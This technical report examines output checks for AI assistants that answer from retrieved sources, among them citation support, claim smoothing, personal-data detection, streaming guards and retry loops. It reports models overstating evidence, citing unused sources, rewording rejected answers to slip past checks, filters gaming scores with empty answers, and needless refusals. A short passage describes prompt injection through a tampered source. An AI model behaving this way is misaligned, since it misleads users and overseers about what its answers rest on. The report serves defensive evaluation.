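Factual accuracy fell by an average of 42 percentage points between the smallest and largest limits, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, but the parser may explain part of it. If longer research produces longer passages with one citation at the end, the parser applies that citation to more sentences, including some it was not meant to cover. The tables also omit the number of citations for each setting, so small differences between neighbouring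 rows mean little, but the overall decline is large and appears in both models.

The cited page may also change after the model reads it. A judge that downloads a new copy could then reject a claim that was accurate when the model wrote it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving the retrieved text and judging the claim against that. The link still needs a separate check, because the reader will see the current page.

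### Claim smoothing

Suppose the insurer's policy had another clause ending cover for burst pipes once a home has stood empty for 60 days. An assistant that reduced the two clauses to "Your policy protects you against burst pipes up to 5,000 euros (Source 1)" would cite a real, relevant document. A judge that read only the clause on burst pipes would find support for the claim, but a customer about to spend the winter abroad would wrongly think they were covered throughout the trip.

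Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from combined evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. In one of their examples, a report discussed a way for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their data. The report claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed only that the method reduces the problem of differing data and the risk to privacy. Performance still falls as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible.

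To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extract a report's main conclusions and search every cited document twice, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. They group the findings by subject so that a judge model can weigh like against like. The judge then scores each claim by the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence:

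- 1: no change
- 2: an added caveat
- 3: a change to its scope, comparison or level of confidence
- 4: a much narrower or more mixed conclusion
- 5: a different conclusion

They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest set, which has 65 questions:

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
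| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The judge, GPT-5, may be too strict. Of the claims it scored 3 or more, a human annotator scored only 62% that high. The annotator and the judge ranked the three systems in that human check in the same order, with Luna smoothing least and Gemini most, so the large gaps between systems are more trustworthy than the percentages.

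One cause may be that the systems rarely read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily omit an exception further down the page.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of their cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. An insurer could do the same by giving the assistant the whole policy and telling it to include the exceptions.

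### Tracing a mistake through a team of agents

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher retrieves and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in the reports back to the agent that introduced the fault. Their method compares each agent's output with what that agent received, and it distinguishes four errors:

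- The agent writes something that its input does not support.
- It relies on input that has no citation.
- It uses cited input but leaves out the citation.
- It keeps some of the necessary citations and loses others.

The tracing starts with the agent that wrote the final report. If the sentence is faithful to that agent's input and correctly cited, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the input, and so on until it reaches the original page. Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 questions. In the table, "invention" means the first of the four errors.

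| System | Claims that their citations support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were inventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The tracing method attributes most of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator, even though its researcher is much less reliable. In a sample of each agent's sentences, 71% of the researcher's contained a mistake, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. The orchestrator is assigned more errors partly because tracing stops at the first faulty agent it reaches. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the faulty sentence to the orchestrator.

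In one chain, AI-Q's search tool summarised some articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment, found in none of them, to share tracking data. The researcher agent repeated the commitment and attached the articles' URLs. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately and kept the citations. The reader received an invented claim with three working links to real articles on the right subject. Because both later agents had passed on their input accurately, only a comparison with the original articles could reveal the error.

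The method's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the shares in the table are approximate.

### Repairing citations

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, each on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The second told it not to use information without a citation. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and to 69.6% with the second. The standard errors are between three and four percentage points, so the gains could be due to chance. The reports' quality scores barely changed.

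Other methods repair the citations after the model has written the answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes one such system, entered in a competition on scientific questions where each question came with ten documents. The system used Corrective RAG to remove weak passages before the model wrote its answer, then CiteFix to delete citations from the answer that did not support their claims.

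| Measure | Without repair | With repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that the cited documents support | 0.741 | 0.758 |
| Relevance of the answer to the question | 0.531 | 0.476 |
| Cited documents that the organisers also chose | 0.766 | 0.692 |

The gain in the first row was not statistically significant over the 47 questions, and it was based on scores from a single judge model that nobody had calibrated against human verdicts. Relevance dropped partly because the system declined to answer when the remaining passages didn't contain the information, which may be better for an insurer than guessing.

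Deleting a bad citation can also make an answer look better than it is. If a program removed "(Source 1)" from sentence (d), citation support would rise from 2 of 3 to 2 of 2, but the invented exclusion would still reach the customer, with no citation to check. Citation completeness would fall from 3 of 4 to 2 of 4, so an operator who measured both would notice. The system has to find a source that supports the claim or change the claim.

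### Support and origin

A model can write a sentence from memory and then look for a document that supports it. The citation is correct and the claim passes all four tests, but the model didn't use the document to produce the claim. Researchers call this post-rationalisation.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model had used the passages it retrieved. They replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false value, the model had used the passages, whereas an answer that still contained the original value meant it had relied on memory. The insurer could run the same test with a copy of Source 1 that gives a false filing deadline of 45 days.

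Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers with a clear result came from memory. The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as for answers taken from the passages. The share of answers from memory depends on how far the false value is from the true one. For the largest model, it was 8.5% when the date was changed by two to five years and 17.6% when it was changed by more than a century, probably because an absurd date makes the model less likely to rely on the passage. The test therefore measures what a model does when its memory and its sources conflict, which may differ from what it does when they agree.

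Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers could not distinguish the two kinds of answer better than chance. They conclude that no support check can, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is true when the documents are unaltered, since the source then supports the claim wherever the model got it. But the edited passages in the experiment no longer contained the remembered value, so a good support check should have rejected those claims. The classifiers' failure to do so shows that they are poor at comparing dates and numbers.

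A model can also cite a source because its wording superficially resembles the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available. Planting words this way redirected 9% to 15% of citations on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

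If a customer reads a correct limit of 5,000 euros and can confirm it in Source 1, it makes little difference to them whether the assistant read the figure there or learned it in training. It matters to the insurer when the policy changes. If the limit falls to 3,000 euros, an assistant that reads the policy will give the new figure, while one that learned the old figure in training may keep writing 5,000 and citing Source 1. The support check would then have to catch an error that could not be predicted from its results while the two figures agreed.

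## What a system does with a flagged answer

Once a check flags part of an answer, the system can change the answer, withhold it or show it with a warning. The right choice depends on the fault. A warning can help a customer reading an uncited sentence, but it can't keep another person's telephone number private when the number is shown beside it.

### Seven responses to a flag

| Response | Faults it suits | What it can damage |
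| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask the flagged words | Personal data | Sentences that need the detail, such as a customer's own number |
| Delete the sentence | Personal data, invented claims | Exceptions and safety warnings |
| Warn the reader | Missing citations, claims the sources don't mention | Trust in correct sentences, if most warnings are wrong |
| Rewrite the sentence | Contradicted claims, missing citations | Correct details that the rewriting changes |
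| Generate a new answer | Several faults at once | Sentences that were right the first time |
| Block the answer | Serious disclosures | Everything else in the answer |
| Send it to an employee | Uncertain cases with high stakes | Speed, and the privacy of data the employee doesn't need to see |

AWS can block an answer that contains personal data, or mask the data by replacing each detail with a tag such as [NAME-1]. Masking would turn sentence (c) of the insurer's answer into something like "[NAME-1] reported the same problem on 3 March and her number is [PHONE-1] (Source 2)". The customer would still learn about a stranger's claim and see a citation to her file. If the answer is blocked instead, the refusal should not repeat the name, because "I can't share Lena Vogt's number" confirms that she is a customer.

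An operator may want a different response for each category of personal data. Hsu and Berlin give the example of a system that monitors telephone numbers but blocks tax numbers. If the detector finds a number but puts it in the wrong category, it triggers the wrong response. In one of their tests, NVIDIA's GLiNER labelled an Indian tax number as a bank routing code.

Deleting flagged sentences is riskiest after a citation check. Suppose the assistant adds "Switch off the electricity before you enter a flooded room." The policy may not mention this, so the sentence has no citation. A system that deletes every uncited claim would then remove the most important advice in the answer. Deletion can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. If the system removes an uncited sentence saying that cover ends once a home has been empty for 60 days, the limit of 5,000 euros appears to apply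 however long the home is empty. A system should first look for a source to cite, and label the sentence as uncited if it finds none.

Deleting doubtful claims can also leave little to read. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a method that scores each claim and uses labelled examples to set a threshold for deletion, aiming for a chosen share of answers to contain no unsupported claims. Before filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers had no unsupported claims. With a target of 90%, about 90% had none, but the system kept 20% to 60% of the claims, and between 22% and 68% of the answers were empty. With a target of 95%, between 49% and 90% were empty.

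*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found similar losses in systems that choose their own searches. It counts an empty answer as fully supported, which can hide errors. If 90% of answers are empty and 4% of all answers contain an unsupported claim, 40% of the non-empty answers contain one. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that such filters can score well by returning empty or vague answers even when the source contains the information.

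### The insurer's answer after repair

The system handles personal data first and deletes sentence (c), because the customer has no right to the information and the answer doesn't need it. For sentence (b), the support check returned the passage that contradicts it, so the system can replace 60 days with 30 and cite Source 1.

Sentence (d) needs more care. The check found nothing about the age of pipes, which could mean that the search missed a document. The system searches the policy again for exclusions, finds none and deletes the sentence. If the second search had returned conflicting documents, an employee should have decided. The customer reads:

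- Burst pipes are covered up to 5,000 euros (Source 1).
- You have 30 days to file (Source 1).

The system should run all three checks again on this version, because rewriting can introduce new faults. Here both sentences have a citation, and Source 1 supports both. The insurer should also keep a record of the original flags, because otherwise nobody may notice that the search is returning other customers' files.

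### Most flags can be wrong when problems are rare

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000,000 answers and 5,000 of them disclose personal data. A check with a recall of 90% gives these results at two false positive rates:

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Wrong flags | 9,950 | 995 |
| Precision | 31% | 82% |
| Disclosures that pass | 500 | 500 |

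The wrong flags come from the 995,000 harmless answers, so even a small error rate produces many of them. In general,

precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*),

where *p* is the share of answers with the problem, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. Cutting the false positive rate improves precision but does nothing for the 500 disclosures that pass.

At the 1% rate, a system that blocks flagged answers would wrongly turn away 9,950 customers. If it sends the flagged answers to employees instead, more than two-thirds of those answers will be harmless. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the danger of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to overlook real ones.

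Most of a citation checker's flags can also be wrong when few references are faulty. On a *HALLMARK* test set in which more than half of the references were faulty, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. About 70% of its flags were right. If only 2% of references were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its flags would be right.

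False alarms also accumulate when a system runs several checks. If three checks each wrongly flag 2% of clean answers, and their errors are independent, the share of clean answers that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

Three checks that each wrongly flag 2% of clean answers would together flag 2% of them if all three made their mistakes on the same answers, and 6% if no two did. A single poor check affects the total far more than this overlap. If one of the three wrongly flagged 40% of clean answers, as RT4CHART did with the sound answers in RAGTruth-Enhance, the total would be 42%, assuming the checks made their mistakes independently.

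### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose, for the same million answers, raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% but also lowers recall from 90% to 70%. The costs below are invented. Each missed disclosure costs the insurer 200 euros on average.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed disclosures | 500 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 9,950 | 995 |
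| Total cost if a false alarm costs 5 euros | 149,750 euros | 304,975 euros |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 30 euros | 398,500 euros | 329,850 euros |

The low threshold prevents 1,000 more disclosures but causes 8,955 more false alarms, so it is cheaper when a missed disclosure costs more than about nine times as much as a false alarm. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does with the flagged answer. Masking a harmless number might cost 5 euros in confusion, while blocking the answer might cost 30 because the customer telephones the insurer instead. An operator who switches from masking to blocking should reconsider the threshold.

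There is a shortcut if the check's score is a reliable probability, so that one in ten texts scoring 0.1 really has the problem. The system should then flag a text when

probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

With the costs above, the threshold is 2.4% for masking and 13% for blocking. Many scores are not probabilities, though. For example, a developer chose the 0.01 score that Presidio gives a possible zip code.

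The operator can instead measure the error rates on its own traffic. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the check reports its verdicts but takes no action. The operator can quickly find false alarms by reading the flagged answers. Misses are much harder to find, because only one in about 1,970 unflagged answers contains a disclosure in the example with a 1% false positive rate. The operator can estimate recall with less work by planting invented customers in a test copy of the records.

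### When the customer sees the text

Displaying an answer as the model writes it makes an assistant feel much faster. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which the first words arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. However, the test used a setting that sends text to the user before checking it, so it does not show how fast checked text can arrive.

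The safest method is to hold back the whole answer until every check has finished, which also gives each check the complete answer. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this method as the default in the company's guardrails library.

A system can instead split the answer into chunks and check each one before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* uses chunks of 200 tokens and carries over the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk as context, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. By default, NVIDIA's system sends each chunk to the user before checking it, so an operator who wants the safer order has to change a setting. The insurer's four sentences are roughly 70 tokens and fit in one chunk, so checking in chunks would be no faster than holding back the whole answer.

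In a longer answer, a chunk might end after "030 23125". The check on the next chunk could use the carried-over text to recognise the whole number, but it could then withhold only the last three digits. Chunks cause more trouble for the other two checks. A sentence may look unsupported until the next one adds a condition, and a paragraph with its only citation at the end looks uncited until that citation arrives. *FreoStream* (2026) similarly notes that checks for harmful content tend to block sensitive but harmless text because they run without the text that follows. But *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that a check that waits until it is certain may let harmful instructions through.

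As a compromise, a system can check and release an answer one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each sentence together with everything before it, then releases it if it passes. The model writes the next sentence during each check, so the user mostly waits for the first one. Across five test sets of harmful content, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point.

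Each extra sentence checked is another chance for a false alarm. Qwen3Guard, another guard model in the comparison, had an F1 of 0.953 on complete answers from one test set. When it checked the same set sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point. An operator should therefore measure false alarms in the mode the system will use.

The fastest method is to show the answer immediately and retract whatever fails a check. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the warning in its fast mode arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the application has to remove whatever is already displayed. The insurer's answer is about 220 characters long, so the customer could read all of it, including Lena Vogt's number, before the warning came. AWS does not support masking in its equivalent mode. Retraction is reasonable for a missing citation, because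 adding the marker a second late does no harm. Microsoft recommends its slower, buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

### Running a cheap check before a slow one

A faster detector reduces the wait no matter how the system releases its text. Hsu and Berlin timed four detectors on 600 real chat inputs of varying length, using the same graphics processor.

| Detector | Median time per text |
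| --- | --- |
| Cisco | 19.9 ms |
| GLiNER2-PII | 26.6 ms |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER | 76.5 ms |
| Privacy Filter | 173.9 ms |

They suggest using the Cisco detector to scan all traffic, so that slower checks only have to read what it flags. If it flagged 2% of answers and Privacy Filter read only those, the average would be roughly

19.9 + 0.02 × 173.9 = 23.4 ms,

compared with 173.9 ms for running Privacy Filter on everything. The threshold for the first scan can be low, because a false alarm there costs a fraction of a second and the slower detector may correct it.

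The slower detector runs only on answers that the first one flags. Since the Cisco detector does not detect people's names, the insurer would also need a fast name detector in the first scan.

*HALLMARK* passes uncertain cases, rather than flagged ones, to a second check. A rule-based program looks up each reference in databases and settles the clear cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the rest. Together they caught 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. When the model decided whether to call the program, it caught the same share of faulty references but wrongly flagged 43.1% of valid ones. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the two-step result as an upper limit. Even with the two-step check's error rates, only 35% of flags would be right if 2% of references were faulty.

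### Generating again until an answer passes

A system can also discard a flagged answer and ask the model for another, which may help. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 programming tasks and allowed one more attempt after a failed check. A fresh attempt raised the success rate from 51% to 60% for one model and from 56% to 63% for the other, but neither gain was statistically significant.

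An imperfect check makes repeated retries more dangerous. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly once in ten attempts, and the check accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system retries until the check accepts an answer or the attempts run out.

| Attempts allowed | Customer gets a correct answer | Customer gets a wrong answer | Customer gets no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
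| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 22.3% | 54.1% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 42.4% | 12.9% |

The check rejects nine in ten wrong answers, yet with up to ten attempts the customer gets a wrong answer 42% of the time. Each retry is another chance for the model to produce an error that the check misses, and the system then stops and delivers that answer.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the general rule for independent attempts at one question. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

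*w* ÷ (1 − *ρ*),

where *w* is the probability that an attempt is wrong and the check accepts it, and *ρ* is the probability that the check rejects an attempt. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. In the example, the share is 0.09 ÷ 0.185, or 49%, whether the system allows one attempt or a hundred.

For an easy question that the model gets right nine times in ten, the same check would leave only 1.2% of accepted answers wrong. But easy questions usually pass at the first attempt, so most retries go to the hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this with computer code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much fuller set on them. Once they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation carried no penalty. When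 the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

Rykhtik's counts give mixed evidence on whether accepted retries are wrong more often than accepted first attempts. For one model, the counts imply that 17 of 54 accepted first attempts were wrong, compared with 8 of 15 accepted retries. For the other model, the figures were 9 of 49 and 2 of 13. The retry counts are small, and the check for some tasks tested little more than whether the program would load.

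Telling the model why an answer was rejected can make matters worse, because the model may reword the answer to pass the check without fixing the fault. If the check rejects "Pipes over 20 years old are excluded", the model might write "Older pipes may be excluded", which is just as unsupported but easier to miss. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a check that is reliable on single answers can accumulate wrong acceptances as the model revises its answers in this way. *Verification Mirage* (2026) ran five rounds of answering and checking in an experiment with medical images. The check wrongly accepted an answer at some point in 88% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. A redesigned check reduced this to 43%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a check on errors made by the model it will supervise,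 because retries will keep producing those errors.

Retries can also spoil good answers. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects and *D* the share of flagged correct answers that it ruins. Replacing every flagged answer helps only if the check's precision exceeds

*D* ÷ (*R* + *D*).

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a break-even precision of 85.9% on reasoning problems, so a retry was about six times as likely to ruin a correct answer as to repair a wrong one. The detector's precision was 87.6%, and none of the retry policies improved accuracy significantly. Under those conditions, retrying the answers flagged by a check with 31% precision would ruin more answers than it repaired, though removing a telephone number is easier than correcting faulty reasoning. The insurer could reasonably allow one retry and then send the question to an employee.

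### Two systems with output checks

*Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (Bokkasam and D, 2026) describes an IBM system designed for banks, insurers and other regulated companies. The system compares each substantive claim in an answer with the retrieved passages. In the paper's tests, this check flagged about 12% to 15% of the claims written by IBM's Granite 8B model. The operator can set the system to remove flagged claims silently, mark them "not verified" or send them to a reviewer.

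Bokkasam and D give no precision or recall for the check, so some of the flagged claims may have been correct. If the flags fell independently, an answer with five claims would contain at least one flag about half the time, and blocking every flagged answer would make the assistant nearly useless. Handling each claim separately avoids this, but removing a claim without telling the customer could hide an exception. The design also sends text to users while the model is still writing, and Bokkasam and D don't explain how the check finishes before the user reads a claim.

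*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant built at the University of South Carolina to answer students' questions about academic policies. The assistant refuses prohibited requests, such as those for course recommendations, before it searches for documents. After the model drafts an answer, another check corrects minor violations and replaces the draft with a standard refusal for major ones. If the system cannot ground an answer in a document, it refuses or refers the student to a human adviser.

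In an initial test with 30 queries, the assistant refused 12 of 14 unsafe queries and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. Torkian and Zhou left the remaining query out of the scores. In one of the misses, the assistant answered a question about the Aiken campus with material from the Columbia campus.

A separate test with 60 queries varied the minimum number of citations, and two people reviewed 20 of the answers at each setting.

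| Minimum citations | Queries refused | Reviewed answers with unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 of 60 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | 6 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

Raising the minimum number of citations from one to three caused two more refusals and brought no measured benefit. Those refusals were probably needless, because a question about a deadline may have only one relevant passage. The samples are too small to show that requiring even one citation reduced unsupported claims.

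Torkian and Zhou also describe "dead-end refusals", in which a legitimate question contains a word that triggers a rule. For example, a student who asks how to appeal a recommendation might get the refusal meant for course recommendations. The system then takes about 150 milliseconds to search for related documents and offer rephrased questions that the student can click. Torkian and Zhou have not yet tested whether students use these suggestions.

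## Why output checks cannot be the only protection

The repaired answer about the burst pipe is correct and no longer mentions Lena Vogt, but before the check deleted her name, the system had already retrieved her file, sent it to the model and perhaps copied it into a log. Other faults cannot be seen in the answer, or come from the documents that the check relies on. These problems give several reasons, some stronger than others, to add protections that act before the output check.

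### Harmful answers that pass all three checks

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant answers questions from the leaflets that come with medicines. A woman asks it how many painkillers an adult can take. She is asking for her mother, whose doctor has told her to take half the usual dose because of a kidney condition, but she doesn't mention this. The assistant replies, "An adult can take two tablets up to four times a day (Source 1)." The answer contains no personal data, matches the leaflet and cites it correctly, so it passes all three checks, but it gives twice the dose the mother's doctor told her to take.

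None of the three checks can find this fault, and better checks could not either, because the doctor's instruction is not in the question, the answer or the source. A support check might have helped if the woman had mentioned the kidney condition. The rewriting step could then have produced "An adult with a kidney condition can take two tablets up to four times a day", and the judge would have found no support for it. An assistant that asks who the medicine is for before it answers might fix the problem.

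Withholding an answer can also do harm. A pharmacy that blocked every answer mentioning a dose would never state an unsupported dose, but the daughter might then guess how much to give. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a safety assessment should count such omissions, though they present this harm as a possibility and report no case in which a filter caused it.

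### What happens before the check runs

Many assistants also open files, call other programs and store notes, and blocking the final answer undoes none of these actions. If an insurance assistant has emailed Vogt's file to the wrong repair company, its answer "I have contacted the repair company" is harmless, but the assistant has already disclosed the file.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often personal and confidential data spreads inside multi-agent systems. They built teams in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to worker agents, and ran them on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario had a store of sensitive data and a list of the items the task required. Any other item from the store that appeared counted as a leak.

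| Where the data appeared | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer, one agent working alone | 43.2% |
| Final answer, team of agents | 27.2% |
| The team's shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between the team's agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the team's three channels | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the team runs, the answer was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. An operator who inspected only the answers would conclude that using a team made the system more private. The 41.7% is a share of all team runs, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of violations that an output audit misses. Among the team runs with a leak, about 61% had a clean answer.

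El Yagoubi and colleagues use a strict definition of a leak, which includes a scheduling agent sending a patient's whole medical record to another agent in the same hospital system, even if no person ever reads it. They distinguish this exposure from actual harm, but count it because systems store these messages and attackers or staff may read them later. The five models they tested also date from 2024, so newer ones may share less.

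### Personal data in reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some products display this trace, and others store it for debugging. A check that covers only the answer would miss a phone number in the trace.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* tested how often models repeat personal data when the policy is that they should not. The researchers put an invented detail, such as an email address or a card number, into each prompt and then asked the model for it. In half of the tests they asked directly, and in the other half they told the model to reason step by step and return both its steps and its answer. They ran 100 tests on each model for each of eleven types of data.

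| Model | Repeated the data when asked directly | Repeated it with step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 77% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 99% |
| Qwen3 | 65% | 94% |
| Mixtral | 92% | 99% |
| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% |

Models leaked the most sensitive data less often. With step-by-step reasoning, they repeated names, jobs and similar details in 98% of tests, but card and social security numbers in 55%. In a second experiment that limited the length of the reasoning, leaks from most models jumped as soon as any reasoning was allowed and then levelled off. Leaks from o3 rose gradually, from almost nothing to 53%, partly because short limits cut off its reasoning.

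These rates are probably much higher than an insurer would see, because every prompt asked for the personal detail. The counts also combine the trace and the answer, so they do not show how often the trace leaked the detail when the answer did not.

The researchers then ran detectors on the models' output and averaged each detector's F1 over the types of data in two ways. The plain average treats all types equally, while the risk-weighted average gives names and jobs a weight of 1, contact details and dates of birth 3, and card and social security numbers 9.

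| Detector | Plain average F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules | 0.472 | 0.632 |
| Simple trained classifier | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.854 | 0.741 |

Claude Opus found more personal data overall, but GLiNER2 did better on the numbers that could do the most damage. The gap on the weighted score is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.740 to 0.937 for GLiNER2 and 0.551 to 0.924 for Claude Opus).

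An operator can fix this part of the problem fairly easily by running the same detectors on traces before storing them. But the detector must not create new copies of the data. While developing their judge, the researchers found that it tended to write long replies and repeat its instructions, which could leak the data again, so they told it not to repeat anything and to return its verdict in a fixed format. Likewise, an insurer's log of flags should record "telephone number, sentence 3" and leave out the digits.

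### Sources that are wrong

A support check passes a false claim if the model copied it accurately from its source, as the example of last year's policy showed. The same thing happens when somebody tampers with a source. If somebody changes the filing deadline in Source 1 from 30 days to 90, the assistant writes "You have 90 days to file (Source 1)", and the claim is supported and correctly cited.

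The check can even introduce an error into a correct answer. If the model had learned the correct deadline in training and wrote "30 days", the check would flag the sentence as contradicting the source. A system that rewrites contradicted claims to match the source, as the insurer's did with sentence (b), would then replace the correct deadline with the wrong one.

A tampered source can also contain instructions. In *2. Input threats*, OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, gives the example of a chat application that answers questions about cars by adding text from a website to the prompt. If an attacker hides instructions on that website, the user may get false information. A judge model that reads the same page will also read those instructions, and OWASP warns that crafted inputs can influence the models used for detection.

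An output check can do little about false information in a source document unless it has another source to compare, so somebody has to control who can edit the documents. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* recommends restricting both read and write access, securing the upload process, keeping a record of changes and testing for unauthorised ones. These measures would not catch a mistake by an employee with permission to edit the policy, so an insurer also needs someone to review important changes.

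### Layers that fail on the same cases

A second check helps only as far as it catches problems the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of disclosures. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 10% still get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each check misses a share *m* of the disclosures and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

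share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

For 1,000 disclosures and a miss rate of 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Disclosures that pass both checks |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (same cases) | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the checks' misses nearly triples the number of disclosures that get through. The correlation is negative when one check tends to catch what the other misses, and then fewer than ten get through.

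The detectors in *Safer Reasoning Traces* did worst on the same texts. The table gives their risk-weighted F1 on text from five of the six models.

| Model that wrote the text | GLiNER2 | Claude Opus as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Mixtral | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 | 0.882 | 0.964 |
| Claude Opus | 0.668 | 0.566 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.619 | 0.256 |

An operator who paired GLiNER2 with Claude Opus because of their average scores would get much less protection on text from DeepSeek-R1. The simple pattern rules scored 0.637 on that text, about the same as their average, so combining them with either detector might work better. But these scores do not show whether GLiNER2 and Claude Opus missed the same items. They also do not prove that Claude Opus has particular trouble detecting leaks in its own text, because GLiNER2 did badly on that text too.

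Protections that use different information are less likely to fail together. A permission check uses the record's owner, and a detector uses the wording of an answer, so an oddly formatted telephone number affects only the detector. But two protections can still fail because of the same mistake. If an employee accidentally files Vogt's claim under another customer's account, the permission check will let that customer's assistant open it. An output check that compares personal details with that customer's records will then find Vogt's number and allow it.

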